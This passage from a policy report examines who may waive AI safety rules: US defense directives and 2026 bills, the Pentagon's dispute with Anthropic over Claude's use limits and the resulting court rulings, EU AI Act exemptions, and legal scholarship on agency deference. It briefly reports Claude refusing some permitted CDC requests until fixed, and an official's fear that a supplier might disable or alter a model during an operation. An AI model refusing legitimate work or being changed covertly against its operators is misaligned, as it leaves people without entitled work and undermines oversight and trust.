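Congress has so far required reports and left the decisions to the department. The fiscal 2024 defense act requires the Secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it, so the committees should learn of the new version even if the public does not. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

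Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary can put details in a classified annex. The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so the department cannot avoid it by reissuing the directive under another number.

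The notice must include an expected duration, but Congress set no maximum and did not require the committees' consent or a public version. The command could have been using its radar-hunting drone for a month by the time the notice arrives.

### The 2026 proposals

Members of Congress proposed several stricter arrangements in 2026, and they disagree about whether urgency alone should be enough.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) in March. It would prohibit the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The Secretary of Defense could waive this prohibition for one system for up to a year and renew the waiver, but could not delegate the decision. The Secretary would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver, and that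 the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. The comparison would have to use the documented error rate of people doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. Congress would receive the certification and supporting test results within five days.

Under the 2023 directive, urgency is a reason to skip a check. Under Slotkin's bill, the Secretary would need both an urgent reason and evidence that the weapon works, and that evidence takes time to produce. Suppose trained crews misidentify one target in 100. Testers would need about 300 trials in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the drone does no worse, and the trials would have to resemble combat. A command facing a surprise attack could meet this standard only if the department had already tested the drone in peacetime, which gives the department a reason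 to test early.

Comparing the machine with a human baseline is also difficult. The military may not have a documented error rate for people doing the task, and matching the conditions is hard when the machine is meant to work where people cannot, for example under jamming. A result that matches the commander's intent can still be a mistake if the commander was wrong about the target.

Slotkin's bill would also require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 as dated January 25, 2023, whatever Trump's rewrite contains. But that version lets the Deputy Secretary waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, so the department could argue that a weapon fielded under such a waiver is consistent with the directive.

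A House amendment from Representative Barrett of Michigan, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is looser. It would ban autonomous weapons from using offensive lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the Secretary could waive the ban after determining that an "imminent threat" to national security requires it. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within five days and describe the weapon, its safeguards and the mission. The amendment would not require evidence of the weapon's reliability or bar the Secretary from delegating the decision. It also sets no maximum length, so a waiver issued for an imminent threat could remain in force for years. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

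A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would move the decision from the department to Congress. According to the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), which her office published, the bill would generally prohibit autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions such as missile interception, force protection and non-lethal force. To field any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary would have to petition Congress, which would vote on a joint resolution under expedited procedures. An approval would last three years. The radar-hunting drone would probably need such a vote, because it is used to attack and not for local defense.

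Gillibrand's proposal would also regulate military AI that is not a weapon. The Secretary would have to designate "high-consequence" uses, including lethal targeting and domestic surveillance. Each would need written approval from an under secretary or the Vice Chairman, realistic operational testing and a legal review. Congress would get 15 days' notice before deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment, but the approval and testing would still have to come first. This proposal is the most likely to cover the command's targeting aid.

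The main objection to Gillibrand's approach is that even an expedited vote takes time, and a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature as well. Members of Congress would also have to judge the reliability of a weapon whose test results are probably classified. However, Congress would be voting on a type of weapon rather than a particular strike, so it could hold the vote long before the weapon was needed.

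| Rule or proposal | Who decides | What they must find | Time limit | When Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (in force) | Deputy Secretary | Urgent military need | None | Within 30 days after |
| Barrier Removal Board (in force) | The board | Not stated | None | No duty stated |
| Slotkin's bill | Secretary personally | Extraordinary circumstances, and errors no more likely than with trained humans | One year, renewable | Within 5 days after |
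| Barrett's amendment | Secretary | Imminent threat | None | Within 5 days after |
| Gillibrand's bill, for weapons outside its exceptions | Congress | Whatever persuades Congress | Three years | Before, since it votes |

The proposal with the best prospects was the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which the committee finished on June 10 with bipartisan support. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the department would have to record how the weapon selected targets and maintain a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up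 For Debate* noted that the draft still does not spell out what human judgment would look like.

The Arms Control Association's account of the draft mentions no waiver clause, an omission that could matter more than anything else in the bill. If Congress wrote the review into law without a waiver, the review would become a statutory requirement that neither the Deputy Secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board could waive. If "the existing review process" includes the existing waiver, the Deputy Secretary would keep the power to waive the review, with a firmer legal basis.

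Legal requirements also need someone to carry them out. The draft relies on the department's operational testing office to ensure that weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An understaffed testing office can let weapons through on too little evidence, without a waiver.

### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

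None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version of the defense act on July 22 by 216 to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no text agreed between the two chambers.

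The department is planning a new command without waiting for Congress to authorize it. In September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs and have some of the powers of a military service. A new unified command needs authorization from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft would permit one. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo in which the officials planning the command set a target of October 1, 2027 for initial operations. They wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

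## Can the company that supplies an AI system insist on its own safety limits?

A supplier can insist on its own limits, but only while the government still wants to buy from it. In 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, drop two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a risk to national security. One federal court has since ruled against the department and another for it.

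The department can waive its own policies, but a contract term changes only if the company agrees.

### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department later got a version for national security work with looser terms than those for commercial customers. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The command's radar-hunting drone would presumably violate the limit on lethal autonomous warfare. The targeting aid probably would not, because an operator approves each target.

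The department worked under these terms without complaint. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That fall the department asked for new terms that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made this a general rule by putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

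The phrase leaves the law as the only limit in the contract, and the main safety rules for autonomous weapons are department policy, not law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Amodei argued that testing showed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

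### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

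Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes. One covers only the Defense Department's supply chain, and the other applies across federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In the risk assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its limits. On March 4, he emailed Amodei about the contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

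### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the broader statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, in California, heard the other claims and on March 26 suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the narrower designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the broader designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. MeriTalk reported that the broader designation therefore still blocked contractors from using Claude on defense contracts.

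In her final ruling on August 27, Lin sided with Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation went beyond the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read the statute as covering covert acts, not a company's open arguments about contract terms.

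Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not dispute its evidence. The government argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version, but the department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it.

Lin also found that the department had skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations assign the risk assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was available. He signed a statement saying so, but Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had considered an alternative.

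On September 25, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding a security risk that the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

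Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges disagreed about what counts as a risk. During oral argument in May, Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so unpredictability can't explain why the department excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors. The remaining reason is that the department did not trust Anthropic, and the courts differ on how much evidence such distrust requires.

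On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggested a different meaning. The request still appeared to be pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

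### What Trump required of suppliers in June

While the lawsuits continued, Trump set a general rule for suppliers in NSPM-11, his June memorandum on AI in national security. National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI system that a mission depends on, or disable or degrade it. Companies also must not be able to change such a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. In a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials argued that dependence on single vendors had left troops exposed.

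This rule makes sense because a supplier that ran the drone's software on its own servers could switch it off during a mission, and no commander should have to depend on that supplier's goodwill.

It is less clear whether the rule also forbids limits like Anthropic's. Lin found that Anthropic already lacked the power to disable a deployed model. A contract term only gives the company grounds to complain or sue. But a supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An agency could reasonably argue that a model trained to refuse targeting requests lets its supplier "prevent use".

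Trump also told agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This instruction covers subcontractors too. The policies range from rapid adoption to keeping ideological bias out of AI, so agency heads have wide discretion to decide what counts as inconsistent. Trump did not set a procedure for a company to contest such a finding.

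Agency heads may create a process for exceptions where a relationship with such a company is necessary for national security. Each exception can last at most one year, though the memorandum does not say whether an agency can renew it. The agency head must personally report each exception in writing within 30 days to the president's national security adviser and science and technology adviser. Trump did not require agencies to tell Congress or the public about these exceptions.

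These exceptions waive a ban on suppliers, not any safety rule. If the company behind the drone's software fell under the ban, an exception would let the command keep buying from it, but the drone would still need its testing and senior review. An exception could even preserve a safety limit, if the agency kept the company on its existing terms. The exceptions also have stricter time limits than the Deputy Secretary's waiver for urgent military need.

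### The reported exception for Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. When Trump signed NSPM-11, Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum allows a waiver for Mythos.

The published memorandum names no company or model. It allows exceptions for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence and "mission-critical applications", and the NSA's use of Mythos could well qualify. But no public document appears to confirm that the NSA sought or received an exception. It would need one only if the termination order applied to Anthropic, and no agency appears to have published a finding that it does. The classified annex or a report to the two advisers might settle the matter, but outsiders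 would not see either.

### Who should set the limit

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that those decisions belong to the president and the voters, not to "unelected tech executives". On this view, "any lawful use" leaves the limits to Congress, the courts and the chain of command, which all answer to the public in some way, while a company answers mainly to its owners. The company's next limit might be unwise or political, and a commander using software from ten suppliers might have to keep track of ten sets of limits.

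The department's best evidence is a December 2025 meeting at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Requiring such a call during a missile attack would be absurd. The company would also be deciding whether to grant waivers, with no public duty to explain its decisions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses.

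Anthropic replied that it never claimed to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that these belong to the department and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed this because an Anthropic executive had asked a defense contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

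Anthropic's stronger argument is that it has seen how its model fails and can refuse to support uses the model hasn't passed tests for, just as a manufacturer can refuse to certify a part without taking control of the aircraft. This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance, because the developer's knowledge of Claude bears on whether it can identify targets reliably, while Congress must decide whether the law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance. A company may still decline to take part in surveillance while Congress leaves that question unanswered.

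Both sides accept that the department can use another vendor, though their language suggests a wider disagreement. Hegseth said the department had other vendors, Amodei offered to help it switch, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose whichever it liked. They disagree about whether a company that insists on its own limits should only lose the contract, as any seller might, or whether the government should also exclude it from other companies' defense work.

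### Does a contract limit work as a check?

Anthropic's limit was a weak direct control on what the military does. The company cannot see the department's prompts or enforce its terms technically, so it would probably learn of a violation only from a leak. The limit depends on officials and contractors obeying what they signed, which they may well do. The department's effort to remove the terms suggests that it expected to follow them.

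The department can also switch suppliers. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards reported in that deal as "safety theater", though his company competes with OpenAI and he is not a neutral judge. If the new supplier accepts broader terms, the old supplier's limit restricts only its own product, and the military can do the same thing with another.

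But switching suppliers takes time. Hegseth allowed six months, and agencies kept seeking Anthropic's newest model even while the government was defending the designation in court. A supplier with a clearly better product can therefore hold out for a while. Trump's memorandum reduces this advantage by directing agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors and use open-source AI, and by letting them build their own systems where commercial ones don't suit the mission. Even if every company adopted the same limit, the government could eventually work around it, and its complaint that private firms are making public policy would be much stronger.

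A supplier that refuses can also lose far more than one contract. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other suppliers have good reason to accept "any lawful use" without arguing, even if their own tests give them doubts.

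Without the refusal, the department would probably have changed the terms in a contract that few people would ever read. Instead, the dispute produced a public court record of what the department wanted and why the developer thought its model was not ready. Senator Slotkin introduced her bill in the same month as the designation. It would write something close to one of Anthropic's two limits into law, so the department could not avoid that limit by changing suppliers.

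## Who decides under the European Union's AI Act?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a national regulator decides whether a high-risk system can go into use before its checks are finished. A court or an independent authority decides whether police can use live facial recognition in public. The Act does not cover military, defense and national security uses, so it gives no one authority to decide about them.

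These rules are law, so a ministry cannot waive them by rewriting its own policy, as the Pentagon can with its rules. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the rules on who decides, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text. However, the amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so for now there are few duties from which the regulator can grant exemptions.

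### Starting before the checks are finished

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as testing, data quality and accuracy. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so a government agency can be a provider. Providers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves. Facial recognition and other biometric systems need an outside assessor if no official technical standards exist or the provider has not fully followed them. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the outside assessor is the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

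The Act treats systems that dispatch emergency teams as high-risk. If the disaster agency were European and had built its own rescue system, it would therefore assess that system itself. But to start using it before finishing the assessment, the agency would need permission from the market surveillance authority under Article 46, so an early start would get more outside scrutiny than an ordinary one.

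The authority can give permission only for "exceptional reasons" of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers a specific system in the authority's country and lasts for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment, though the EU set no maximum number of days.

The national authority must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the other member states about each permission, though it can leave out sensitive police data. They have 15 days to object. If nobody does, the permission counts as justified. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country concerned, hears from the provider and the user, and decides whether the permission is justified. If the Commission finds that it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it. OMB's memorandum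 does not give OMB a similar power over American waivers.

Article 46 also allows a narrower exemption than an American waiver does. A chief AI officer can waive the testing itself. A market surveillance authority can let a system into use before the assessment procedure is complete, but only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's requirements.

The disaster agency would struggle to meet this condition. The system must be tested before it goes into service, and the agency still has 100 days of testing to do. A strict authority would have to refuse, however close the hurricane was. Yet the European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies Article 46 on the grounds that getting new technology quickly may be crucial for people's health and safety. Article 46 would do little for that purpose if it helped only providers with nothing left to do but paperwork. An authority might accept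 partial test results, but Article 46 does not specify how much evidence the authority needs.

A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence a decision. This resembles the reclassification of American systems. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. It cannot use this route if the system profiles people. The public cannot see the register entries for police, migration and border systems.

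### Starting first and asking afterward

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can use a high-risk system without first getting permission, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission "without undue delay" during or after the use. If permission is refused, they must immediately stop using the system and discard all its results and outputs.

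This is the disaster agency's most realistic option with a storm four days away. But the storm might pass before the authority answered, and by then the rescue teams would have gone wherever the system sent them. A refusal would still help by keeping the agency from using the system in the next storm, especially if the agency had to finish its tests in the meantime.

The duty to discard outputs works better for police than for rescuers. It stops police from keeping a suspect list they had no permission to produce. In the hurricane, discarding the outputs could destroy the best evidence of whether the system sent teams to the wrong streets, because Article 46 makes no exception for records that an investigator or a bereaved family might need.

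### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 generally bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places. Such a system compares people with a database as they pass a camera, without their active involvement. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of police using facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament wrote in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that such surveillance can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling.

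The ban has three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They may also look for suspects in listed crimes if the national maximum sentence is at least four years. In each case they can use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

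Even then, police need approval for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must be satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary, proportionate and limited to the time, area and people required.

Suppose a child disappears from a railway station at six in the evening. If police cannot get approval in time, they can switch the system on at once, but they must apply by six the next evening and explain why they could not apply sooner. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results, though they may keep material they obtained lawfully under other rules. American law on emergency surveillance orders follows a similar sequence.

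The 24-hour limit applies to the police, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the court's answer. Unless national law requires a faster ruling, a two-day search could be over before a judge had looked at it. If the results then had to be deleted, the police would still lose the matches they had made. Whatever the court decides, nobody may make a decision based solely on the system's output if it would harm a person legally.

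In urgent cases, police can register the system late, but they must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Amos Toh wanted the same rule for American agencies. The EU's rules have an odd gap, however, because Article 5 has applied since February 2025 but relies for the details of the assessment on Article 27, which does not apply until December 2027.

The approval rule covers only live identification, a limit that Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) examines. The Act treats short delays as "real-time" to keep police from using them to avoid the rule. The ban does not apply when police run last week's camera footage through the same software. Separate conditions will govern that use, but the EU has postponed those to December 2027 as well. The approval rule also excludes prisons and border control areas, which do not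 count as public places, and uses other than law enforcement.

### What member states have done

A court cannot approve live facial recognition until its country has passed a law allowing it. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a European network of digital rights groups, therefore describes police use as banned in practice wherever a country has not updated its law. Governments may allow all, some or none of the Act's exceptions, and may set stricter rules. Article 5's approval rule does not bind police in Ireland and Denmark, because those countries' treaty arrangements exempt them from the EU's rules on police use of personal data.

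Hungary is the most disputed case. In March 2025 its parliament extended police facial recognition to minor offenses, including taking part in a banned assembly. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* argues that this violates the Act. The laws clearly do not fit the exception for crime suspects, since minor offenses do not carry four-year sentences. However, the ban applies only if the Hungarian checks are fast enough to count as real-time, which is less clear.

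France's data protection regulator concluded in December 2024 that the interior ministry had not used real-time facial recognition in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU ban on high-risk AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved*. The regulator also sent municipal police six formal notices about breaches of the rules. The conclusion about the ministry covers the period before the ban, so it does not show that the ban changed what the ministry did.

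The Act should eventually produce better figures. Police must report each live use to two national regulators, which tell the Commission each year how many requests were made and how they were decided. The Commission must then publish annual reports. A high share of refusals after urgent use would be a sign that police were starting too early. If courts almost never refused, it would be harder to tell whether the police were careful or the courts were lenient.

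### Military, defense and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of the type of organization, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. The command's radar-hunting drone and its targeting aid would both fall outside the Act.

The AI Act's recitals give two reasons for excluding national security and military uses. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of the member states, so the EU has little power to legislate on it. The recitals also describe public international law as a more suitable framework for military uses, particularly lethal force.

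The treaty argument gives a strong reason for the EU not to decide, but each country could still give the decision to its own court or regulator, and the Act leaves that choice to national parliaments. The argument that international law can substitute for approval is weaker. Many states have a treaty duty to check that new weapons are lawful, but each state does the check itself, so the decision stays with the government that wants the weapon.

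The gap matters most inside a country's own borders. Police who want to scan the faces in a city square for a suspected terrorist need a judge's approval, but the Act requires no approval if an intelligence service scans the same square for national security reasons. Preventing terrorism can plausibly count as either police work or national security, so how a government describes the operation can affect whether it needs a judge's approval. The Act does not provide for anyone to check that description beforehand.

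The exclusion has limits. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the Act still doesn't restrict the army's military use of it. If the command lent its targeting software to the police to track smugglers, the police would have to make sure it complied. But a regulator could enforce this only if it learned of the loan, and both organizations would have good reasons to keep it secret.

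### Which rules apply now

In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time for the high-risk duties. Under the same amendment, the main dates are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most bans in Article 5, including the one on live facial recognition | February 2025 |
| Article 46 | August 2026 |
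| Duties to tell people about AI, for example when they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for policing and emergency dispatch | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

The power to grant exemptions under Article 46 therefore took effect 16 months before the first requirements it could relax. Until December 2027, the disaster agency would not need the market surveillance authority's permission, though other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

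Lawmakers at least voted on this delay in public. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for the amendment, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

Public authorities also get more time to bring older systems into compliance. A high-risk system in service before the requirements for it take effect does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. If the disaster agency started using its system in November 2027 and did not significantly change the design, it would have almost three years to comply, but if it waited until January 2028 to finish its tests, it would have to comply immediately. This gives agencies a reason to deploy systems before they are ready.

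## What are the arguments for the agency, an independent body and a court?

The best argument for letting the agency decide is that it can act immediately on what it already knows, but other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong, which is the best argument against. An independent body or a court would be more impartial, but either might know so little, or take so long, that its review would do more harm than it prevented by stopping bad exemptions. The best choice depends mostly on how long an exemption lasts and how soon its harm appears.

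Little of the scholarship concerns AI. Legal scholars developed these arguments in writing about powers to waive statutes and about the US government's actions after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

### The case for the agency

Posner (2013) argues in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* that Congress and the courts should defer to the president's policy decisions during national security emergencies, a view he calls the deference thesis. He gives four reasons, and each applies in some form to an agency that wants to skip a test.

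One argument for letting the agency decide is its expertise. The executive has people with training and experience in countering threats, which most judges and legislators lack. The disaster agency likewise knows more about floods and rescue crews, but it has no such advantage on its untested software. Experience also doesn't guarantee good judgment. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* cites the war in Iraq, when the Bush administration diverted resources from the places where al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding.

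Speed is a better reason to let the agency decide. One official in a hierarchy can sign a waiver the same day, while a panel has to meet first. This matters a great deal when someone must decide within hours, but much less after the first few days, when an outsider has time to review the decision.

Posner's third reason is secrecy. Congress and the courts normally work in the open, and he thinks they would lose much of their value if they worked in secret. This argument is stronger for the military command than for the disaster agency, which has little need for secrecy when it responds to a hurricane.

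Finally, Posner argues that the president answers for the result. Officials can conceal the "inputs" to counterterrorism policy, but not the "output", meaning whether terrorists kill civilians. The disaster agency faces similar pressure, since people will notice if the boats come late. But voters see a failure to act far more easily than the harm an action causes. A family whose street the software ranked too low would know that nobody came, but not why. Pressure for visible results can therefore push an agency toward granting exemptions.

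In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule respond to the related worry that governments sacrifice minorities in a crisis. They argue that this is no more likely in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are in a worse position to correct it during an emergency. Even if they are right, an agency that gives some people too little weight all year will presumably do so during a storm as well.

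Another argument for agency waivers is that Congress will write more specific rules if it knows that an agency can lift the ones that work badly (Barron and Rakoff 2013, *In Defense of Big Waiver*). The paper distinguishes "big waiver", a power to set aside the core of a statute, from "little waiver", a power to excuse exceptional cases such as exports of uninspected grain in an emergency. Legislators who are unsure about a strict testing rule for AI might pass a vague one, or none, if no agency could waive it.

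Barron and Rakoff want conditions on this power. A new administration's different politics should not be enough to justify a waiver. The agency should explain, from present facts, why departing from the rule would serve the law's own purposes better than following it, and it might also limit the waiver's duration and reconsider it before renewal. OMB's first ground for a waiver, that compliance would increase overall risk, fits this standard well. Its second, that compliance would impede critical operations, does not, because the agency can meet it without showing that anyone is safer. (Barron and Rakoff would accept a waiver for some other purpose if the law stated that purpose openly, which OMB arguably did.)

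Barron and Rakoff's example of bad design is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement in order to build barriers on the Mexican border faster. The Secretary has to publish the decision but not explain it, and opponents can sue only over constitutional violations. Homeland Security used the power to waive more than thirty statutes. Barron and Rakoff complain that Congress did nothing to protect the purposes of those other laws.

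They contrast this with the school law, which the Education Department could waive for up to four years at a time for states that applied. The Education Department was waiving parts of a law it was responsible for carrying out. To build its own fence, Homeland Security was waiving laws that other agencies administered. A deploying agency that waives OMB's testing requirement for its own software looks more like Homeland Security.

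Favoritism is another risk. Deacon notes in *Administrative Forbearance* that the legal scholar Richard Epstein attacked "government by waiver" partly for this reason. An agency could, for instance, excuse one vendor from tests that its competitors had to pass.

### Does urgency call for discretion?

Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, argues that urgency is the main reason for following rules in an emergency room, since staff who already know the steps have little need to stop and think. When his daughter lay in a coma after a fall, two nurses hurried in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and did it again. They understood the danger of delay, but they also knew that people under pressure make fatal mistakes. Holmes therefore disputes the assumption, made in the argument from speed, that people in an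 emergency do better without rules.

Posner replies that rules suit situations that recur. Hospitals have learned from long experience what goes wrong in a transfusion, whereas after September 11 the government did not know how many attackers remained or what they planned. Even hospitals set their rules aside if, say, the emergency room runs out of soap. And unlike terrorists, patients have no reason to study a protocol to get around it.

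Posner's argument fits the command better than the disaster agency, at least in the first days of an attack that nobody expected. He concedes that routine emergencies do not call for deference, and adds in a footnote that the case for deference would be weaker if al-Qaeda attacked again, because the government now knows more. Hurricanes come every year, so the unfamiliar element for the agency is the software, which is a reason to check it.

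### How much of the harm does the agency feel?

A simple model shows how an honest agency can still grant bad exemptions. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that:

- V is the value of using the rescue system now instead of waiting 100 days for the tests;
- p is the chance that the skipped tests would have caught a serious failure;
- H is the harm that this failure would do if the agency used the system for those 100 days.

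The exemption is worthwhile for the public if V is greater than p × H. But if the agency bears only a share, a, of the harm, it will grant the exemption whenever V is greater than a × p × H.

If V is 10, p is 0.05 and H is 400, the expected harm is 20, so the exemption leaves the public 10 worse off. If a is 0.3, the agency counts only 6 of that harm against the benefit of 10, and goes ahead. It would make the same mistake for any V between 6 and 20.

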